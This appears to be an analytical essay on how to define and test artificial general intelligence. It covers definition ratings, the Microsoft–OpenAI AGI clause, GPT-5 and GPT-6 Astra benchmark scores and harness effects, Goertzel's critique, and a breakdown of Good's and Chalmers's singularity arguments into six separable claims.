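| Family | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
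|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human task performance | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels of AGI | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Psychometric (*A Definition of AGI*) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial |

Aguilera Briones does not add up the ratings, because a total would hide the differences between definitions. The method has had little testing. One person wrote the criteria, picked the definitions and scored them, and Aguilera Briones concedes that nobody knows whether other raters would agree. The table also omits the measures proposed by Legg and Hutter and by Goertzel.

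The ratings also depend on the definition's purpose. Aguilera Briones wants a definition that can settle a dispute. A government that wanted early warning of dangerous systems might sensibly accept false alarms, but they should not be acceptable in a contract that strips a partner of its rights when AGI arrives. An economist forecasting job losses may do best with the economic definition, despite its middling ratings.

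### A worked example

Kurzweil's standard and *A Definition of AGI* make a useful pair because both compare the machine with an educated person. For the table's first row, Aguilera Briones scored a looser composite definition, which requires a machine to match or beat humans at most cognitive tasks, so the row doesn't show how Kurzweil's wording would score.

Kurzweil's wording deserves a partial rating for testability, because it makes clear what would count as a failure but includes no list of tasks and no rule for when to stop testing. Breadth is also partial, because "any" requires a range of abilities without specifying the fields. The wording rates low for autonomy, which it doesn't mention. It rates partial for its human standard, because "educated human" is imprecise. Stability is low, because a critic can always think of another task after the machine succeeds at the last one.

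*A Definition of AGI* does better, mainly because it fixes its ten areas and their weights beforehand. Aguilera Briones rates its testability as high. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of tasks that people can assess by hand and supplement with the best tests available at the time. Two careful assessors could choose different tests and reach different scores, so a rating of "partial" seems at least as fair.

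Suppose a model beats a well-educated adult at law exams, programming and essay writing, but remembers nothing from one session to the next. It fails the test in *A Definition of AGI* because it gets no marks for storing memories. It also fails Kurzweil's standard as worded, since educated people can learn something on Monday and use it on Friday. It would meet Kurzweil's standard only if "any cognitive task" were changed to "many cognitive tasks".

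Aguilera Briones examines a claim of this kind, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. The comparison with an educated adult makes the claim sound strong, but the claim doesn't require the full range of that adult's abilities. Its supporters can reply that the strict definitions are unreasonable, since a machine that does most of what an educated person is paid to do should count as AGI even if it lacks a humanlike memory. This is a serious argument for a definition based on tasks, but supporters need to present it openly as an argument about which definition to use.

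### How the choice goes wrong

People often accuse sceptics of changing the criteria for AGI once machines meet them, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the criteria do keep shifting as machines master tasks that once seemed to need human intellect. Some of these changes are legitimate. If people expect only a general intelligence to play chess well, and Deep Blue then does so without being able to do anything else, they have learned that chess was a poor test and can replace it while keeping the same idea of general intelligence. But it would be unfair to announce a pass mark, watch a system reach it, and then claim that the mark was always higher.

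A fair revision has a date and a published reason, and applies only to later results. Aguilera Briones says the second version of ARC-AGI met these conditions, but it was much harder than the first, so scores on the two aren't comparable.

Another common mistake is to confuse ability with autonomy. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, and the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book includes "autonomous self-control". The Levels of AGI framework grades autonomy separately, which seems wiser, because an operator can change a system's autonomy without changing the model. The same model might answer one question at a time for one customer and run unsupervised for a day for another. Calling the second system an agent doesn't clarify much. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that the word has no standard definition and treats autonomy as one of five dimensions,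 alongside learning, goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and consistency over time.

None of the definitions above requires consciousness. Burnell and colleagues use "metacognition" to mean abilities that a test could check, such as whether a system can detect when it is likely to be wrong, rather than inner experience.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft and OpenAI contract

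A definition can also serve the people who write it. The best-documented case is a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The only public definition was in OpenAI's charter. Aguilera Briones, relying on public accounts of a private contract, reports that OpenAI at first had the power to decide when AGI had arrived. If so, OpenAI both wrote the definition and judged whether it had met it, and it stood to regain valuable rights by deciding that it had.

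In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a different test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This was much easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", and it protected Microsoft from OpenAI declaring AGI early. But it had little to do with general intelligence. A narrow system that was very good at placing advertisements could in principle earn $100 billion, and a fully general one might earn nothing if its makers gave it away.

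In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged.

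Two months later the companies removed most of the terms that had depended on it. The terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April give it a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* gives the same terms. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concludes from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies, and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read it the same way. Aguilera Briones cautions that the public documents don't show whether the expert panel still has a role or why the companies changed the terms. But the licence and the payments now run to fixed dates, so a declaration of AGI would matter much less to either company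 than it once did.

The companies could renegotiate because both were parties to the contract. Aguilera Briones worries more about governments that write another organisation's definition into their own rules, since they may have no say when that organisation revises it.

### The case for dropping the concept

Some researchers think the trouble lies with the concept and that no better definition will fix it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI makes a poor goal for the field, for six reasons:

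- People who share the word wrongly assume that they share an aim.
- A vague goal makes it hard to design an experiment that could prove a claim wrong.
- Definitions present choices about which abilities matter as neutral science. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one of their examples.
- Money, fashion and luck can make a goal popular without good reasons for it. They cite the charter's focus on economic value and the race for top benchmark scores.
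- The promise of a general tool lets developers put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight different meanings of "generality" in machine learning.
- The pursuit of AGI can exclude disciplines and communities that ought to help set the goals.

They recommend pursuing several specific goals, accepting more than one approach to them, and involving more kinds of people in choosing the goals. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has raised a related doubt, saying that AI researchers tend to treat intelligence as something a machine can have more of, while many cognitive scientists study it as a set of abilities suited to particular bodies and surroundings.

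The argument about vagueness is strongest against statements that use "AGI" without explaining it. It is weaker against a definition with ten named areas and a pass mark, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that the Levels of AGI paper avoids the first problem by discussing the disagreements openly. The argument about values still applies to precise definitions. Giving auditory processing the same weight as mathematics is a choice that no experiment could prove right. A school-leaving exam involves similar choices, but people can use its results if they know what it covers.

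In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) makes a more technical objection. Psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to a pattern that Charles Spearman noticed in 1904, not to having many abilities. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in their scores. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in language models' benchmark results, treating each model as a test-taker. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one factor explained 90 per cent of the variation.

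The pattern then seemed to weaken. On a set of four benchmarks, the main factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. So as models became more capable, their abilities became less "general" in the psychologist's sense. Krakauer suggests using the "dimension" of intelligence instead, meaning the number of separate abilities needed to describe a group of systems.

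The evidence for the decline is weak because the last group contained only four models, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. Moreover, a correlation describes a population of test-takers, so it can't show whether a particular system has the abilities of an educated adult. A machine that could do everything people do would meet Kurzweil's standard even if all other models' scores were uncorrelated. Krakauer's objection is a good reason not to cite psychology as support for the word "general", but it doesn't make the ability-based definitions incoherent.

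Burnell and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the confusion and want to build better tests. They think people both overrate and underrate current systems because nobody has measured general ability properly, and that this makes AI harder to govern well. The two positions overlap, because Burnell's profile of ten separate faculties comes close to the specific goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want. Much safety research doesn't need a definition of AGI. As Aguilera Briones notes, researchers can study whether a model deceives its users without deciding whether it is an AGI. They need a definition only when a claim, a law or a contract depends on the label.

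## How to test whether a generative system is general

Even when people agree on a definition of AGI, a system's test result depends on the model, how the tester combines the scores, and how much memory the surrounding software gives the model.

### Scoring a model on ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* includes scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues split the ten points for each area among narrower abilities. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus get two points each.

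| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Say whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a closed can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
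| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft novel the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; notice that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
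| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 missed 43 points, 22 of them for memory: ten for storage, six for retrieval and six for working memory. In retrieval, it quickly produced ideas from its training but lost all four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. It lost another seven points for speed, partly because it handles images and sound slowly. It scored zero on visual reasoning, such as rotating a shape mentally, and on adaptation. An example of an adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which the player must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt.

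The total rose by 30 points between the two models. Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning accounted for 13 of those points, and sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, accounted for 10, while memory storage did not improve.

These scores are less precise than they appear. Assessors choose their own questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not give the whole test to a sample of adults. They say a score of 100 per cent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area. That is a higher standard than a college degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing efforts of this kind for lacking robust comparisons with human performance and not covering the whole of human cognition.

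A model may also have been trained on the test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues advise assessors to rephrase them or to use similar but distinct ones. Burnell and colleagues would go further, with private questions in several formats and an independent auditor. They would also report how uncertain each score is, since a generative model can give very different answers to the same task on different attempts.

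The table stops at GPT-5, a model more than a year old, and omits OpenAI's later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The 57 per cent figure is therefore too old to represent the state of AI in late 2026. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within the next year, and named hallucinations and continual learning among the obstacles.

### How the averaging rule decides the result

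Adding up scores from ten equally weighted areas is the same as taking their arithmetic mean, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 90 per cent in nine areas and zero in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81 per cent, which sounds close to AGI. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. A system that scored 81 per cent in every area would get 81 per cent under either method.

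Hendrycks and colleagues see the problem. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and they warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent but no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants a single number that already includes the penalty. He starts from the generalised mean,

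M(p) = ( (1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ )^(1/p),

where sᵢ is the score in area i, n is the number of areas, and p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. With p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. For two areas with scores of 90 and 10, the three results are 50, 30 and 18.

Fourati doesn't choose one value of p. He averages M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1:

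score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

Applied to the areas in *A Definition of AGI*, his method gives much lower figures than the simple total. (He worked from a total of 58 for GPT-5, a point above the one in the table.)

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati gets 16 per cent because he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on the number chosen. A millionth of full marks gives about 16 per cent, while one per cent would give about 39 and a trillionth about 4. His averaged score is less sensitive to this choice, and with a true zero it would fall only from 24 to about 22.

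He also calculates what would happen if a future model raised its memory storage score from zero to 30 per cent and improved at nothing else. The arithmetic mean would rise by just three points, while the geometric mean would jump from 16 to about 55. The geometric mean seems to better reflect how much an assistant that now starts afresh each day would gain from being able to remember past events.

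But a harsh averaging rule makes the score depend heavily on how the evaluator divides the areas. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing memories and retrieving them as two areas. If they had counted them as one, GPT-5 would have scored 20 per cent for memory as a whole. With no area at zero, its geometric mean would have risen from zero to about 54 per cent over nine areas. The same merger would move the arithmetic mean by only about four points.

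Fourati offers some outside support for his measure. The measure gives GPT-5 a score of 24 per cent, which is closer than 58 per cent to its results on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet's second benchmark, where versions of GPT-5 got between about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two tests with different scales can agree by accident, and a handful of matches can't rule that out. The case for a harsh rule has to rest on whether the abilities depend on one another. In people they do, to some extent, because someone who can't hold a problem in mind can't reason about it for long, but a machine can sometimes work around such a gap.

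Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that make up for abilities a model lacks. A developer can compensate for missing memory storage by putting an entire codebase into the model's input, or for unreliable recall by attaching a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues think such fixes create a brittle illusion of generality and fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated experience. A buyer might reasonably not care how a system remembers as long as it does. This disagreement matters when a tester has to decide which workarounds to allow.

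### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the third of Chollet's benchmarks, is a set of small turn-based games on a grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public before launch. It scores a model by comparing the number of actions the model takes on each level with the median for the people who finished that level.

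The baseline excludes people who gave up on a level, so it is stricter than it sounds. Humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

Early AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's staff were puzzled that a model able to finish a Pokémon game scored so low, so they examined how the official harness ran it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again at each move from only its past actions and brief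 notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model could no longer see its earlier actions.

OpenAI reran the public games with two changes. The model kept its reasoning from move to move, and the software summarised the record when it grew too long (compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score because it was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results are consistent with this result.

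ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the newer model with both kinds of harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which here meant keeping Astra's hidden reasoning and compacting long records. These are the scores on ARC Prize's semi-private games:

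| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores, published together, were 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. With the Standard harness, going from low to maximum reasoning effort more than tripled the score, probably because a model that keeps losing its earlier reasoning has to redo it at every move. Oddly, the model scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, raising the effort made almost no difference. The run with the higher score cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for the other.

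Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made this comparison. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8, which is still a very large improvement between two models from one company.

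Astra's two scores suit different comparisons. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model works under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a machine with people. Human testers could remember their reasoning between moves, and a person who had to rely on notes instead would surely do worse. Burnell and colleagues likewise favour testing the whole system, with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They accept the drawback that changing the harness changes how intelligent the model appears.

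In a third setup, a harness called PRO-LONG let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, model the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the result effectively human parity on the benchmark.

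ARC Prize still declined to call Astra an AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its criteria afterward. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games, however, have fixed rules, definite goals and no chance events, and real work seldom has all three. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

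Another reason for caution, which ARC Prize only touches on, is that counting actions measures only how much experience of the *game* a player needs. It leaves out the experience that went into training, which for Astra was vast, and the cost of thinking. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, so both training experience and the cost of thinking would have to be counted before anyone could say that Astra learns as efficiently as a person in general.

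### Goertzel's list of weaknesses, three years on

Test scores show what a system fails at. Goertzel argued in 2023 that the failures of language models had a common cause, and that improving the models step by step would not remove it with any realistic amount of computing power. *Generative AI vs. AGI* describes a language model's knowledge as a huge store of special cases, with a clever way of picking the one that fits the situation. The store looks general because it covers so much of the internet. Goertzel calls such a system "closed-scope" because its range, though broader than any one person's knowledge, is limited to the kinds of task that people have already written about.

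He expected particular failures to disappear quickly and asked readers to judge the pattern of failures. GPT-4's failure on one of his examples barely lasted until publication. At a conference in June 2023, the logician Selmer Bringsjord presented a problem that GPT-4 had failed to solve: find a whole number n such that if n is prime, then every positive whole number is prime. Four works because it is not prime, and an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. By September, GPT-4 solved the problem with a tool for running code.

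The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is patchy, and much of it concerns GPT-5, but it is enough for a provisional check.

| Weakness in 2023 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Invents facts and references | GPT-5 got 0 of 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, like GPT-4 | Still there in 2025 |
| Has no lasting memory of its own experience | GPT-5 got 0 of 10 for memory storage | Still there in 2025 |
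| Has poor models of the world | Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games; GPT-5 got 0 of 2 for visual reasoning | Reduced |
| Misjudges what other people know | GPT-5 got 2 of 2 for theory of mind; GPT-4 got 0 | Gone on simple tests |
| Breaks down in long reasoning | GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, deduction and planning | Gone at school level, reduced beyond it |
| Doesn't notice its own confusion | Astra wrote code to check its predictions | Reduced |
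| Has no goals of its own | Astra discovered the aims of games without instructions | Reduced in part |
| Writes banal, uninventive prose | No agreed test | Unsettled |

Reasoning has changed most. Goertzel discusses a school competition problem on which GPT-4 chose a sensible method but then concluded that the greatest common divisor of some number and 18 was 5, although 5 does not divide 18. He worried that nonsense at any one step would ruin everything after it, and it seemed intuitively clear to him that no variation on the same architecture would reason at the level of PhD research. OpenAI now credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open mathematical problem. If that claim holds up, his intuition was wrong, at least for mathematics, where a system can check its steps.

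Hallucination fits Goertzel's diagnosis better. A model that learns to produce likely text will state a fact if the fact is common in its training data, and otherwise may state something false that resembles one. In his example, a user asked ChatGPT for books on the mathematics of lists and received five titles, none of which existed. Goertzel thought partial fixes were possible, such as training the model together with a database of facts, but that a thorough fix needed a system that compares its claims with reality as a basic part of how it works.

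Goertzel's claim about world models is the hardest to judge. He knew that language models could form them. Researchers had trained a model called OthelloGPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that they could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. Goertzel replied that Othello is a tiny world and that the training games covered it thoroughly. He predicted that world models would be patchy and inconsistent wherever the training data didn't cover the world so fully.

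Astra's results weaken that reply. The games were new to it, and in its notes it invented an almost algebraic shorthand to record objects, coordinates, rules and sequences of moves. It seems to have built a model of a small world from little data, which counts against the idea that such systems can only recycle familiar cases. But the games' worlds are small and tidy, and we can infer little from them about how Astra would cope with a hospital ward.

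The row on goals contains two of Goertzel's complaints. The first was that programs such as AutoGPT, which asked GPT-4 to make a plan and then carry out each step, pursued goals in a very simple-minded way. Later systems pursue goals far better. The second was that human goals grow out of a person's life and change with it, while a model's goals come from its user. That is still true, but a test of general *ability* can leave it out, and many people would rather machines didn't acquire their own goals.

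Nobody has a good way to settle the last row. Goertzel asked GPT-4 for a beat poem about failure and got tidy verses full of smoky dens and jazz. He compared them with Allen Ginsberg's much stranger "Ode to Failure". The contrast is funny and convincing, but it rests on one reader's taste. Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate creativity and test it objectively, because judgements of quality depend so much on the field. ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation as a subject for its next benchmark.

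### The hybrid design he proposed

Goertzel wanted to keep language models, but as one component among several. The centre of his design, OpenCog Hyperon, is the Atomspace, a large network of nodes and links that represents facts, procedures, goals and memories in a common format. Several kinds of program read it and write to it. One reasons with probabilities, another evolves small programs by trial and selection, another blends existing concepts into new ones, and another directs attention. When one program gets stuck, the others are supposed to help.

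The language model sits to one side in what Goertzel calls a Neural Space, and the system translates between ordinary language and its own programming language, MeTTa. Goertzel describes a cycle that would let the two halves improve each other:

1. The language model writes some text.
2. The system translates the text into logical statements.
3. The reasoning programs draw conclusions from them.
4. The system translates the conclusions back into ordinary language.
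5. Engineers add them to the training data and retrain the language model.

He also imagines direct connections. For Othello, a node that stands for a square on the board could link to the neural network's pattern of activity for the same square.

The design is attractive because its parts have complementary strengths. A language model is good at spotting patterns in messy material, while a logic program keeps every premise available throughout a proof. However, the 2023 paper reports no test in which the design beats a language model, and Goertzel concedes that logic-based systems had not yet combined generality with large scale. He is also judging his own project against its competitors.

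Yoshua Bengio and Edward Hu sketched another hybrid, which joins a language model to two other modules. One searches for the shortest description of the patterns the model has found, and the other learns from rewards. The hope is that short descriptions would help the system generalise better and hallucinate less. Goertzel points out that the search has mostly proved intractable, though nobody had tried it with the resources that went into GPT-4.

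Developers have added outside memory and tools to language models, roughly as Goertzel forecast. But he classified a system by which component coordinates the rest, and in Astra that is still the language model, so calling today's agents hybrids would not prove him right. If agents of this type become generally intelligent, his main claim is wrong, however many tools they use.

### Has AGI arrived?

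Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2023 that large language models are "an off-ramp" on the road to AGI, a remark Goertzel quotes. One of his arguments is that errors compound. If a model has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, and can never undo a mistake, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting 100 steps right in a row. He also argues that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world, which a child learns about by looking and touching. LeCun would rather train systems to predict what happens in the world, in an abstract form that leaves out unpredictable detail, and have them plan by predicting the results of their actions.

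The arithmetic about errors is correct, but its assumption is doubtful because a system that checks its work can recover from a mistake. Goertzel himself reports an early demonstration in which GPT-4's score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 54 to 84 per cent when researchers got it to write programs that verified its answers. The argument about the physical world is stronger, and success on a mathematics test or a grid game would not refute it.

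Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since long before ChatGPT that neural networks do well on cases close to their training data and badly on cases further from it. He thinks reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules, combined with neural networks in a hybrid. Goertzel says that conversations with Marcus prompted him to write his paper. Marcus can cite Astra's algebraic notes and the maze programs it wrote as evidence that the system did well when it used symbols. His opponents can answer that nobody had to build the symbolic part, since the language model wrote it.

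Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. They reason that no human is infallible or good at everything, so it is unfair to demand either from a machine. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes two executives whose companies profit from the idea that AGI is here. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a little more guarded at Astra's launch in September. He thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and expected people to look back on Astra as roughly the point when AGI appeared.

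Much of this dispute is about definitions. A model with no lasting memory fails the standard in *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote, but Chen and colleagues can compare it to a person with severe amnesia, whom nobody would call unintelligent. The two sides can agree on everything the model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to support a verdict on Astra either way. Even Sam Altman, Brockman's colleague, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

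But some of the dispute is about facts. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales is confident that people can find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Anyone with access to Astra could check this by giving the same tasks to it and to a few eight-year-olds. Whether Astra can learn a job over several months, as a new employee does, is also a factual question, and a more important one than how it scores on any game.

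LeCun's claim is also factual, but it concerns what a method can ever achieve. A language model that passed a demanding test of general intelligence would refute it, but one that failed would not prove it, because a later model might pass.

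## How to break a singularity claim into parts

A test of general intelligence measures what one system can do at one time. A singularity claim also predicts what will happen next, and a machine could pass every test of general intelligence without any of those predictions coming true. Most of the predictions come from one argument, so this section starts there.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

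I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph of his 1965 paper. In numbered steps, Good reasons as follows:

1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
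5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. A machine that could design a better one might not do so, and the improvements might shrink. If the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of ability and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

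People who quote Good often leave out the condition in step 5. Yudkowsky, for example, ends his quotation just before it. The condition matters because it shows that Good treated control as a separate question. He was sure an ultraintelligent machine would set off an explosion, but he did not assume it would be docile.

Good also starts with a machine that is already far above the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers added the earlier stages in 2010. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for machines at the human level, "AI+" for machines above it and "AI++" for machines far above it:

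1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within years or decades. "Within centuries" sets only an outer limit, so Prinz (2013) goes too far in concluding that AI++ will not come in the lifetime of anyone now alive, unless people find ways to live much longer. Someone who says that superintelligence is here, or due next year, can't base that date on the argument.

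A defeater could block any of the premises. A disaster could end AI research before anyone built human-level AI. People could build it and decide to go no further, or the machines could lack any motivation to build successors. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained on his blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. He also complained that "absent defeaters" seemed to mean absent anything that might get in the way. If so, the premises would be nearly trivial, since anything will happen unless something prevents it.

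The published version is better because it defines the three levels, and a defeater as something that stops intelligent systems from *using* their capacity to design intelligent systems. If human-level machines turned out not to have that capacity, that wouldn't count as a defeater, and Chalmers's second premise would be false.

### Six separate claims

Good's first step combines two claims, one about level of ability and one about range, because his machine surpasses people at everything. His third step, like Chalmers's second and third premises, adds that machines improve their successors. The words "explosion" and "soon after" add a claim about speed. Good reasons about a single machine, "the first", but neither he nor Chalmers gives a premise implying that the others fall behind. Good's condition about docility raises the question of whether people would still be in charge. The philosopher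 Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, describes the predicted result as a break in human history after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents.

A full singularity forecast therefore makes six claims, and each could fail while the other five hold.

| Claim | How it could fail alone |
|---|---|
| Human level | Machines with a wide range speed up AI research, but progress levels off while they are still worse than a competent adult at most tasks |
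| Wide generality | Machines outdo people at mathematics, programming and AI research, but cope badly with medicine, law and management |
| Self-improvement | Human researchers with far more hardware still make all the important advances |
| High speed | Machines design their successors, but each generation takes years because experiments and chip factories are slow |
| One system in the lead | Several companies reach each stage within weeks of one another |
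| Action without human direction | The leading system does only what its owners tell it to do |

Few people assert all six claims. Kurzweil's singularity, in which people connect their brains to AI, doesn't require a single leader or machines that escape human direction, so it would be unfair to reject his forecast by attacking the last two claims. It would be equally unfair to defend the first two and expect agreement about the rest.

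### Multiplying the probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the six claims a 70 per cent chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. Even at 90 per cent each, it would be only about 53 per cent. Someone can therefore think each claim is likely and still consistently think it unlikely that all six are true.

But the claims depend on one another. Machines that matched people across a wide range of work could do AI research, so the first two claims make the third more likely. The chance that all the claims are true is therefore the chance of the first, times the chance of the second *given the first*, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. If the first has a 70 per cent chance and each later one has a 90 per cent chance given those before it, the result is 41 per cent.

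Connections between the claims can also lower the probability that all of them are true. For example, if progress is fast because companies copy one another's methods, a single leader becomes less likely. If six claims each have a 70 per cent probability and we don't know how they are connected, the probability that all six are true could be anywhere from zero to 70 per cent. The figure of 12 per cent depends on assuming that the claims are independent.

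A sceptic can also abuse the method by splitting the forecast into more claims. Twelve independent claims at 70 per cent each have a joint chance of just over 1 per cent, even though the forecast describes the same future. A low figure for the full forecast also doesn't mean that life will go on as usual. If the six claims are independent, at 70 per cent each, the chance that at least five hold is 42 per cent, and most worlds where that happens would be very strange.

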